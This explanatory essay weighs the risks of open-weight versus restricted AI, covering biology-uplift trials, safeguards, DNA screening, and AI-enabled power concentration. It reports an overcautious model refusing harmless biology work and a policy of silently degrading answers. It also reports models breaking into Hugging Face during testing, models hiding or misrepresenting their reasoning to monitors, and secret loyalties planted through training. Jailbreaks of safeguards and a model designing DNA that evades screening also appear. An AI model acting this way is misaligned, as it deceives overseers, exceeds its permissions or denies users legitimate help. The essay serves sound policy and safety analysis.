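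In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave hard biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants who could use AI, mostly models from the first half of 2025, were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

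Those effects are large, but only ten people took the written and multiple-choice tests, and some participants already had experience evaluating AI models. Nobody had to do an experiment. The finding about safeguards is more worrying, because about 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting the models to provide information that could be used to cause harm.

Writing a usable laboratory plan is a step closer to doing the work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a study in which non-experts wrote plans for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. The institute also found that the best models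 scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about experiments that had gone wrong.

### What happened in a real laboratory

The best test of whether such help carries over to practical work is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The researchers gave everyone safety training and a well-equipped laboratory, but no instructions for the experiments. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block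 help with dangerous biology.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So AI didn't help on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance.

The trial can't rule out a large effect, because so few people succeeded in either group. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

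There were also signs of a modest benefit. About 69% of the people with AI managed to grow human cells to the required standard, compared with 55% of those without, and they did it about six days sooner on average. They also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks afterwards, and their best estimate was that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, had earlier imagined an AI that multiplied the number of people able to engineer a virus by eleven. Models from mid-2025 don't seem to have come close to that, although modest gains at several stages would multiply.

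One reason models that outscored virologists helped novices so little is that, in the DNA assembly task, they often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and novices couldn't tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it. About 40% of the people with AI never showed it a picture of their work. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

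The UK AI Security Institute's account of its own laboratory studies is more worrying. It says novices with AI could succeed at hard tasks, and that those who used AI more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship in the cell-growing task. The institute hasn't published enough detail to explain the difference, and its heavier users may have been more motivated. The randomised trial therefore deserves more weight.

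A real attack would be harder than the trial in some ways and easier in others. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, whereas an attacker would have to arrange everything and make the parts work together. But an attacker could also take longer than eight weeks, study at home, already be a biologist, or use a much better model than anyone had in the summer of 2025.

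### How much help do the 2026 models give?

Most public evidence on newer models comes from planning exercises and tests that developers run on their own products. In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards for general use. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it can replace the world-leading specialists even a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.

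Anthropic wasn't sure whether Mythos 5 had crossed the first threshold, so it treated the model as if it had. It thought the model hadn't crossed the second, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists had relevant specialist knowledge, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

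This is good evidence that AI can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge on paper, at least for biologists, but much weaker evidence about novices. In a separate trial, five teams of three planned an imaginary biological catastrophe with Mythos 5, and none produced a plan without critical gaps. The teams found the model least helpful with acquiring and producing the agent, the stages where an attacker must handle physical materials. Reviewers also complained that it began with overoptimistic plans, made errors that could ruin an experiment, and recovered poorly when someone pointed them out.

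Anthropic also tested how well Mythos 5 could help with chemical weapons. Experts rated its help at or near a specialist's level, slightly higher than in biology, but thought the attacks would still run into problems of physics and large-scale production. Chemical weapons are also less likely to cause a catastrophe because, unlike pathogens, they don't multiply.

In September, Anthropic reported broadly similar results for the next version, Mythos 5.1. Biology experts gave it a median score of two out of four for uplift, meaning it saved them meaningful time. No expert rated it as highly as a world-leading specialist. When the company repeated the crop exercise with five teams, those with a specialist did slightly better, though the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had one.

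These ratings depend heavily on who gives them. Two of the three chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 compared it to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it zero. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and has an interest in selling its models. Still, its conclusion that it can't rule out substantial help for novices goes against that interest. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also added safeguards because they couldn't rule out such help from their own models.

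### Blocking dangerous requests

A developer that hosts its model can offer most of the model's abilities to everyone and restrict the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI limits the full biological abilities of GPT-6 Astra to companies it trusts, according to Notebookcheck.

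The safeguards also block legitimate science. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% in August because the model had been refusing too much harmless work. It continued to block virology and toxicology requests that could have harmful uses. The size of the cut suggests that most of the people the original filter blocked posed no threat, and these are the people advocates of wide access want to help.

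Safeguards on hosted models have improved, but skilled people can still get past them. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a general way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a method that made one model answer questions about biological misuse. For a model released six months later, this took more than seven hours. A task that takes an expert that long is a considerable obstacle for a novice, and the developer may notice the attempt and fix the weakness.

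With an open-weight model, an attacker can try in private, as many times as they like, to get past the model's refusals, or can train the model not to refuse. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, argue that capable models running on local hardware have ended any prospect of detecting misuse. Detection isn't quite as hopeless as they suggest, since an attacker still needs a laboratory and supplies. Pan and Cheng propose taxing developers according to how much their models add to the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which would give companies a reason to limit access to the models that add the most risk.

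### How dangerous are open-weight models?

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. This is a much better test than asking an unmodified model dangerous questions, because an attacker who has the weights could train the model too.

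Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss might let people do slightly more in biology than other open-weight models did, but that it wasn't a substantial advance. These findings helped persuade OpenAI to release the model.

The comparison with o3 offers limited reassurance, because o3 outscored 94% of virologists even though OpenAI had judged it to be below its threshold for high biological risk. The comparison with other open-weight models is a sensible measure of marginal risk, but it depends on what other developers have already released. If each of ten releases raised an attacker's chance of success by 10% relative to the one before, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but the chance would end up about 2.6 times as high.

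Other developers of open-weight models have published less about biology. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies, including Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, and listed a trial with human participants only for Anthropic. In 2026, government testers and others reported mainly on how well GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could hack, which is a poor guide to how much the models would help in a laboratory.

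The randomised trial is indirect evidence about open-weight models. Its participants used models without biology filters, much like someone using an open-weight model of the same ability. If mid-2025 models gave novices only modest help, their open-weight equivalents probably did too. But the best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months, so anyone can download a model that is more capable in general than those in the trial. Nobody can say with confidence that novices get only modest help from the open-weight models of late 2026, let alone that they will from those that match Mythos 5.

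### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material at all, instead of training it to refuse dangerous requests. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the data before training several small, 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models performed much worse than unfiltered ones on the dangerous topics and about as well on everything else.

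The researchers then tried to undo the protection by training the models further on biological text. The models resisted as much as 300 million tokens of it (a token is a word or part of one), which was more than ten times better than earlier methods that try to remove the knowledge after training. Someone with the weights can't simply unlock the missing knowledge, because the models never learned it.

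However, the protection failed when the researchers put the missing information into a prompt, because the filtered models could still use it. An attacker who gave the model a search engine and a collection of scientific papers might therefore regain much of the help that filtering was meant to remove. It is also unclear how well filtering works for much larger models, which can work out more for themselves. The UK AI Security Institute calls the evidence early and says it isn't clear how precisely developers can target the filtering in practice.

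Filtering still looks like one of the more promising ways to publish weights with less biological risk. It would make a model less useful to some virologists, but they could apply for gated access to another one. However, filtering only works if developers choose to do it, and it doesn't affect models people have already downloaded.

### Specialised biological design tools

Besides chat models, scientists use AI trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to predict what a molecule will do or design a new one. A beginner can't use these tools to learn laboratory work. Their main danger is that they might let a skilled person make something worse than anything found in nature, which would raise the damage from a successful attack more than the number of people able to attempt one.

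Researchers have already used an AI model to generate the whole genome of a significantly modified virus, although it infects bacteria rather than people. Designs often fail in testing, so the user still needs a laboratory and the skill to work in it.

Access to these tools is much less restricted than access to the leading chatbots. Bengio and colleagues cite one study that judged 23% of the best-performing tools to have high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source. Another study found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. Many of the tools come from university laboratories, where publishing code is normal and helps other scientists check and extend the work. Google DeepMind, by contrast, gives only selected researchers access to its protein designer, AlphaProteo.

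Chat-based agents can now operate biological design tools for people who don't know how to use them, so restricting only chatbots or only design tools will protect less than it used to. There is little research on how much these agents help novices.

### Checking orders for DNA

Some defences work whichever model an attacker has. Someone building or modifying a pathogen would probably need synthetic DNA, which most people buy from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening can still block an attacker after a model's weights are public, but only if nearly every supplier takes part, because an attacker could order from one that doesn't.

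AI design tools can weaken this check by redesigning a dangerous protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that they had used open-source tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern on a computer. When they ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs, the programs missed many of them.

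The researchers kept the problem quiet while they worked with the software's suppliers on a fix. Afterwards, the programs caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work like the originals. Nobody made the proteins, so it isn't known how many would have been dangerous. The missed 3% is still a weakness, but an attacker can't test the screening very freely, because every flagged order gives the company a reason to investigate the customer.

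This is an encouraging case of defenders finding a weakness and repairing it before publication, as they do with software. The open tools that helped them find it would also have helped an attacker exploit it. Chat models may present a similar problem. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could design DNA that evaded screening and would still work, and the model succeeded for two of ten pathogens. The company wasn't confident that scores on this test reflected real-world success, but the result is a good reason to keep updating the screening software.

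### How quickly could society respond to an epidemic?

If prevention fails, the response has to be quick. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine eleven months later, in December. That was much faster than for any previous vaccine, but most people in poor countries waited much longer for a dose. Governments and vaccine developers have since adopted a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days.

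If an outbreak began with 100 infections and doubled every week, it would reach about two million people by day 100. At that pace it would run out of people to infect in about six months, well before a vaccine that took eleven months was ready. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or avoid each other, but the early weeks matter a great deal, and an attacker could release a virus in several places at once.

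AI can help to design vaccines, but design wasn't the main delay for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. Moderna settled on the sequence for its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome. Trials and building up production took the rest of the year. Better AI might shorten some of this work, for instance by predicting which candidates will fail, but researchers would still have to give people the vaccine in a trial and wait to see what happens. Giving everyone a more capable model would do little to speed that up.

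Air filters can be put in place before an outbreak, as can several other defences that Bengio and colleagues list: antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, better disease surveillance and safer laboratories. These would also save lives in natural epidemics, so they are worth having even if no one attempts an attack. They take a long time to build, though. If a developer withholds a dangerous capability for six months before others match it, DNA suppliers may have time to update their screening, but six months is too short to refit the world's schools and offices with better ventilation.

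## What catastrophic risks come from keeping advanced AI in few hands?

A developer that withholds a dangerous capability to give others time to prepare still has that capability. Withholding it keeps the number of capable actors low, but each of them may be much more dangerous if nobody else is strong enough to stop them. If five groups each had a one in a thousand chance per year of using AI to seize control of a major country, the combined risk would be about 0.5% a year. That is five times the risk from a thousand people who each have a one in a million chance a year of causing a catastrophe.

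These numbers are invented, but many advocates of wide access think the real comparison is similar. In a 2024 essay, the British policy institute Chatham House called concentration of power a fundamental risk of AI that only wider access can reduce.

### Howard's argument

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued that keeping advanced AI in few hands risks catastrophe. He was responding to a proposal that governments license the developers of the most capable models.

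Howard argues that any general-purpose tool can do harm. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, just as nobody can build a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. Regulators who insist on a guarantee therefore have to keep the model itself from the public and let people use it only through a restricted service. But the developer's staff still have the full model. They can retrain it, study its inner workings and use it to build a better one, so their lead will probably grow.

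Strict licensing is unnecessary if AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten society. If AI does become that powerful, licensing gives the most powerful technology in history to a few companies and the officials who supervise them. Howard thinks the resulting imbalance of power could itself destroy society, because large imbalances have historically led to violence and subjugation.

Restrictions would also affect who gets the full model. People who crave power would seek jobs at the companies and agencies that control it. Rich organizations could train their own model for about $100 million, by Howard's estimate. Criminals could get the full one through theft, bribery or blackmail, while everyone else would have only a chatbot.

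Parts of Howard's argument have aged badly. Training a leading model now costs billions, so many fewer organizations can afford to do it. Howard also argued that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. Howard could call testing a kind of use, but then rules about use would have to apply inside developers' own laboratories. Howard also thought there was plenty of time, citing an estimate of less than a 1% chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043. Progress since then makes waiting harder to justify, but it also makes the imbalance Howard described more worrying.

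### How a small group could seize a country

Overthrowing a government usually takes the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners failed partly because troops in Moscow wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this obstacle, because a leader who could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems would no longer need to persuade them.

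The report describes three ways this could happen. In one, a head of state or other leader openly makes AI workers loyal to them personally. A human officer might disobey an illegal order, but an AI trained to put the leader above the law would carry it out.

Another risk is hidden loyalty. Someone who controls a model's training could make it secretly serve their interests while behaving normally. If that model helps train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. A government could install such models throughout its army and civil service without knowing whom they serve.

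A small group with exclusive access to the strongest AI could use it to plan a coup, manipulate people or hack into military systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that hacking an automated army is especially attractive because the attacker could take control of it, not just disable it.

Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, also describes slower ways for a few companies to gain power. Governments currently benefit from having healthy, productive citizens because those citizens pay taxes. If AI companies paid nearly all the tax, governments would have less reason to look after anyone else. The companies could also influence what people believe. In one fictional scenario, two AI companies want to merge, and citizens ask AI advisers that run on those companies' models whether the merger should be allowed. The advisers argue persuasively that it should.

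No one has yet carried out a coup like this, and several things would have to go wrong first, including armed forces giving AI systems a lot of autonomy without adequate safeguards. Hadshar accepts that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and that a group that took over one government would still be a long way from controlling the world. But a coup might not need many machines, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army did not intervene.

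A regime that took power in an AI-enabled coup could also last much longer than one installed by an ordinary coup. Dictators have always depended on police, soldiers and workers who might desert them. AI police might never desert, and they could watch for the first signs of organized opposition.

### Models that only their makers can use

Some companies already have exclusive access to advanced models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. More than two dozen sources described internal debates about these models. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely, and some want to keep future models internal or stop training new ones.

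The sources were anonymous, and nobody outside the companies can measure the gap. But some evidence of what the models can do is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years.

Keeping a model internal for safety would create the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues worry about, even if nobody intended that. It also wouldn't remove the other dangers; an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. A company that can't trust a model's account of its reasoning will also struggle to rule out that the model has a hidden loyalty.

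Developers already make decisions about access that affect many other people. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes a policy Anthropic adopted in 2026 that could silently make its model's answers worse if a user seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski was more troubled that the company had "assumed the decision was theirs to make". He accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons and that many leaders of AI companies are thoughtful, but he fears a "permissioned frontier" where scientists need a company's approval to do the most important work.

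The reversal is mildly reassuring because outside criticism worked. But it worked because people found out and the company cared what they thought, and neither is certain when a company uses a model only internally.

### Single points of failure

If one organization holds the only copy of a dominant model, a spy who steals the weights could become as powerful as that organization overnight, while the public still has nothing comparable. Howard thought theft would be easy but documented no case. Howard's argument also has some tension in it, because power becomes less concentrated the more often weights leak. The worst case is probably a single leak to someone ruthless who keeps it secret.

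Politicians could also take control without stealing anything. Howard warned that a board that licensed AI developers might become the most powerful group in the world, which would give companies and politicians a strong reason to capture it. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two hosted models, and a government with worse motives could use the same power against critics or political opponents.

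A third danger is that everyone relies on one flawed system. Suppose ten hospital networks all use the same model, which has a 1% chance per year of failing disastrously. If they used ten different models with the same failure rate and unrelated flaws, the expected number of hospital networks that fail each year would be the same, but a failure would usually affect one network instead of all ten.

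| | One shared model | Ten different models |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one network fails | 1% | 9.6% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1% | Practically zero |

Variety is better if society can cope with one network failing but not all ten, and worse if a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, as might happen if each model could help someone release a contagious virus. The argument for variety is therefore fairly strong for hospitals and power grids but weak for access to dangerous biology.

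Open weights also don't guarantee that people will use a variety of models. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) cites research showing that downloads from Hugging Face are concentrated on relatively few models. A million people who download the same model get the same flaws, and the developer can't repair their copies.

### Watching everyone

Instead of restricting models, governments could try to prevent misuse by letting everyone have powerful technology and watching what they do with it. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom imagined an extreme version called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around their neck, with cameras and microphones that constantly send recordings to AI systems. If the AI detected something suspicious, a human officer would watch the recording and could question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculated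 that at $140 per person per year, governments could monitor everyone for less than 1% of world economic output.

Even a very accurate system would accuse many innocent people. Suppose 800 people among eight billion are planning mass murder, and the system catches 99% of them while wrongly accusing only one innocent person in 100,000 each year. It would accuse 792 plotters and about 80,000 innocent people, roughly a hundred for each plotter. Bostrom thinks that if attackers had already destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning innocent people at that ratio.

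Bostrom lists serious objections to the Panopticon and doesn't say that governments should build it. It could protect dictators from rebellion and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A bad regime that captured a world government strong enough to impose the system everywhere might never allow an alternative. But waiting until the danger is obvious might not work, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days before an attack. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and using little of its power, but whoever took over the government could then use all of it.

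*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that such surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient. Good enough vaccines or protective equipment could stop an engineered pandemic without it, and a government that sees everything might not use its power well. For example, economists have long known that farm subsidies are wasteful, but nearly every country has them because they benefit a small, politically active group. Bostrom's defenders reply that his hypothesis concerns technologies that devastate civilization by default, so a pandemic that vaccines could stop falls outside it. They are right about the definition, but the objection is still useful because it's an open question whether AI will create any technology of that kind, and better vaccines make it less likely.

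*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If that is right, an even larger share of accusations would be false.

Surveillance could result from wide access to advanced AI as well as from restricting it. Howard thought that controlling AI development would eventually mean policing personal computers, since people can connect them over the internet to train a model together. But once a dangerous model is public, governments that want to prevent its misuse have to watch everyone who might have a copy. Before that, they can concentrate on a few developers and large data centres, which is why *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues for acting early. Someone who dreads a surveillance state therefore has some reason to support controls on the most dangerous models, provided that those controls stay narrow.

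Hosted access also involves surveillance. A developer that can spot a terrorist's questions can read everyone else's too, and a government can demand the records.

### Do open weights check the powerful?

Open weights limit power most clearly by giving people privacy. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in Journal of Democracy, Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation imagines a dissident who needs AI to plan a protest by morning. If she uses a hosted model, her government might obtain her questions from the company, or a spy might steal them. Running an open-weight model on her own computer keeps her questions private, and she doesn't need a credit card that a foreign company will accept.

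Gladstein has spent two years helping activists use AI, and describes tools they have built to help prisoners' families and to communicate when the internet is down. These tools are a serious benefit that hosted models can't easily match. But planning a protest doesn't require a model that could help someone make a virus, so Gladstein's argument supports publishing capable models, but not necessarily the most capable ones. Gladstein also concedes that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the AI agents that activists need. Governments can also download the same weights and use them for censorship.

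Open weights also limit a company's ability to cut off people's access to AI. When Anthropic switched off its two models in June, anyone running a downloaded model could keep working. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that if open models always lag behind, businesses will depend on a handful of firms for the best AI. That dependence is a weakness even if nobody attempts a coup.

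It's much less clear that open weights would help anyone resist a government or company with vast computing power. Two people with the same weights can have very unequal capabilities, because many models give better answers with more computation. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rough rule that using ten times as much computation to run a model is equivalent to using about five times as much to train it. By this rule, someone who used a thousand times as much computation on each question as another user would get answers as if their model had been trained with about 125 times as much. They could also run far more copies of the model.

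Ord concludes that if progress comes mainly from using more computation when a model runs, open weights will do less to protect people from a tyrant and be less useful to terrorists with little money. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* cites scholars who argue that even fully open models don't give people a meaningful say as long as a few firms own most of the computing power.

*The open weight paradox* cites Epoch AI's finding that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. This should let activists and small countries do much more than they can now. But powerful governments and companies benefit from lower prices too, so falling prices don't by themselves close the gap between the two groups.

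How well slightly older models can check the leading developer's power depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles once a year, a developer with a six-month lead is always about 1.4 times as capable as its closest rival. But if AI speeds up AI research, so that the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the same six-month lead makes the leader nearly nine times as capable by its fifth doubling. Growth like this can't continue forever, but a few weeks of overwhelming superiority might be enough for the leader to cause a catastrophe. Open-weight models about three months behind the best public ones might therefore be a decent check during steady progress and almost useless during a sudden acceleration. If companies' private models are well ahead of their public ones, as Mills reports, open-weight models are more than three months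 behind the leader and already a weaker check than they appear.

An older model can still help with some kinds of resistance, such as journalists going through leaked documents or a hospital protecting itself. Researchers can also examine its weights for hidden loyalties, though they learn little about a newer model that the company hasn't released. But an older model doesn't help against an army whose AI systems openly obey the president.

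### Checks that don't need universal access

Outside experts could search the strongest models for hidden loyalties before any government used them. If each team of experts had an independent 30% chance of finding a hidden loyalty, the chance that at least one team would find it would be 83% with five teams and 99.9% with twenty. Giving the model to a million more people would add almost nothing to that chance, while the risk of misuse would keep rising with the number of users.

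The teams would have to be independent, though. They might all use the same methods and miss the same things, and a president could pressure twenty teams far more easily than a million people. A sensible group would include universities, several branches of government and perhaps allied countries, with a legal right to publish what they find. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts wider participation in evaluating AI as a major benefit of open weights, but says this doesn't settle whether developers should release any particular model.

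Competing developers can also check each other. If Anthropic and OpenAI both have powerful unreleased models, either could probably respond if the other used its model against the rest of the world. But both are American companies, so the US government could try to take control of both at once. More competitors would make that harder, though in the race models, developers usually take less care over safety when there are more of them.

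Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers and governments set rules against using AI to help anyone seize power, and audit models for hidden loyalties. They also want several independent groups to share access to the strongest capabilities. In armed forces, that could mean AI systems that refuse illegal orders and come from different suppliers for different units, so that no one person can command all of them. These rules address personal loyalty to a leader, which open weights don't, but people in charge can remove them. Hadshar warns that leaders might do this as soon as the rules become inconvenient. She also notes that nearly everyone would lose from extreme concentration, including most people who are powerful now. This gives legislators, generals and rival companies good reasons to defend the rules while they still can.

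Konwinski would rather create a "research commons", an alliance of universities, companies and public funders with enough computing power to work on the most advanced AI. The commons would make outside scrutiny much better informed. Konwinski admits it couldn't match the largest companies' budgets, so it would probably be better at criticizing those companies than at resisting them.

Chatham House's claim that only wider access can reduce concentration of power is therefore too strong. Still, the alternatives to wider access mostly don't exist yet, while people can already download open weights. According to Hadshar, only a few dozen people are working on the risk that AI will concentrate power.

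### Is concentration the lesser evil?

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that if AI makes it cheap to build weapons that nobody can defend against, some authority would have to keep everyone else from getting them. Threats of retaliation stop working when there are too many actors, and protecting against every possible attack costs far more than launching one. The essay predicts that the American and Chinese governments will take control of the most advanced AI and restrict everyone else.

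It tentatively suggests that this would "probably" be all right. Advanced AI could make goods so plentiful that a few slightly generous rulers could provide everybody with an excellent life while giving up little. They could protect this arrangement by threatening the selfish rulers with the same terrible weapons, much as North Korea deters the United States.

A reply to the essay points out that people also enjoy dominating others, and that North Korea's weapons protect rulers whom its citizens have no way to threaten. On this view, cheap weapons are good because they make ordinary people dangerous to their rulers, and ordinary people gained political power when firearms let a peasant kill a knight.

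The reply argues well against relying on rulers' generosity, but its case for cheap weapons of mass destruction is poor. Unlike a gun, which a peasant could aim at a knight, a plague can't be aimed at the government, so threatening to release one mostly threatens other ordinary people. If attack is far easier than defence, the essay is probably right that someone has to restrict these weapons, but wrong to treat who does it as a minor concern.

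Lasting tyranny could be a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic, or worse. Suppose that publishing a model would add a 1% chance over the next decade of a pandemic that killed 100 million people, each losing 40 years of life. The expected loss is 40 million years of life. Now suppose that restricting the model would add a 0.1% chance of a century-long tyranny over eight billion people, and that living under it for a year is 5% as bad as losing a year of life. The expected loss is also equivalent to 40 million years of life.

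Changing these assumptions can reverse the answer. Restriction would be ten times better than release if the tyranny lasted ten years, but ten times worse if it lasted a thousand. A pandemic that killed everyone would outweigh nearly any tyranny that people eventually escaped. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, and people disagree about how bad life under a tyranny would be. So reasonable people could accept the same evidence about AI and still disagree about releasing a model.

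Surveys of experts don't settle the question either. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years above 10% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and also for the centralization of power, even with practical precautions. But either $100 billion in financial damage or a million deaths counted as catastrophic, so many of the outcomes they had in mind may have been far less severe than a global plague or permanent dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that their scale may have put unequal harms in the same category, since lasting authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They didn't ask how much wider or narrower access would change either risk.

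*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that concentration alone doesn't establish that a catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts one also has to explain why courts, elections, rival institutions and public resistance would fail to correct it. That demand is fair, and Davidson and colleagues partly meet it by explaining how AI could replace the people whose cooperation those institutions need. Advocates of restriction should likewise explain why defences against misuse would fail.

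Each danger can also cause the other. A terrible attack with a public model could lead frightened voters to accept emergency powers and constant surveillance, which a government might never give up. A company or government that tried to seize power with a secret model could start a war, or lead its rivals to release their own models in self-defence.

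## What should be released, to whom and when, if others will catch up?

When open-weight models are only months behind, withholding a model mostly determines who gets its capabilities first and how long everyone else waits. Some people find substitutes faster than others, so the same decision might delay a lone extortionist by half a year and an intelligence agency by a week. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem mathematically.

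Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, may respond to a developer's refusal by stealing the weights, distilling the model, buying access through a middleman or using a foreign model. Opportunistic attackers act only if access is cheap and easy. Distributed defenders are the many software maintainers, companies and public bodies that could use the model to protect themselves and others.

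The developer has four options:

- controlled access, which means keeping the model hosted or gated indefinitely;
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model and the developer publishes the weights later;
- open weights with safeguards, published at once, with refusals that skilled users can remove;
- open weights with minimal restrictions.

### Who has to wait?

Suppose the developer chooses controlled access and each group then finds a substitute at a constant rate of s per year, so its average wait is 1/s years. Commey's main example uses a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of about 13 and 17 months. Adversaries therefore get the capability four or five months before defenders, on average. If the developer publishes the weights instead, this gap disappears because both groups can download them on the same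 day.

The same reasoning works for any pair of rates. Withholding a model gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. (Commey counts later years for less than earlier ones, which changes the size of the gap but not which group has the advantage.)

That sounds like an argument for publishing. But the third group changes the picture, because opportunistic attackers find hardly any substitutes by themselves.

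| | Chance of having a substitute after a year of withholding | What publishing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Distributed defenders | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to zero | Nearly 100 percentage points |

On these numbers, publishing helps opportunistic attackers most, defenders less, and sophisticated adversaries least, because the sophisticated adversaries are the most likely to have had the capability anyway. Whether publishing is a good idea depends on how many opportunistic attackers there are, how much damage they do, and how much protection defenders build. Commey says explicitly that the result about waiting times doesn't settle whether to publish.

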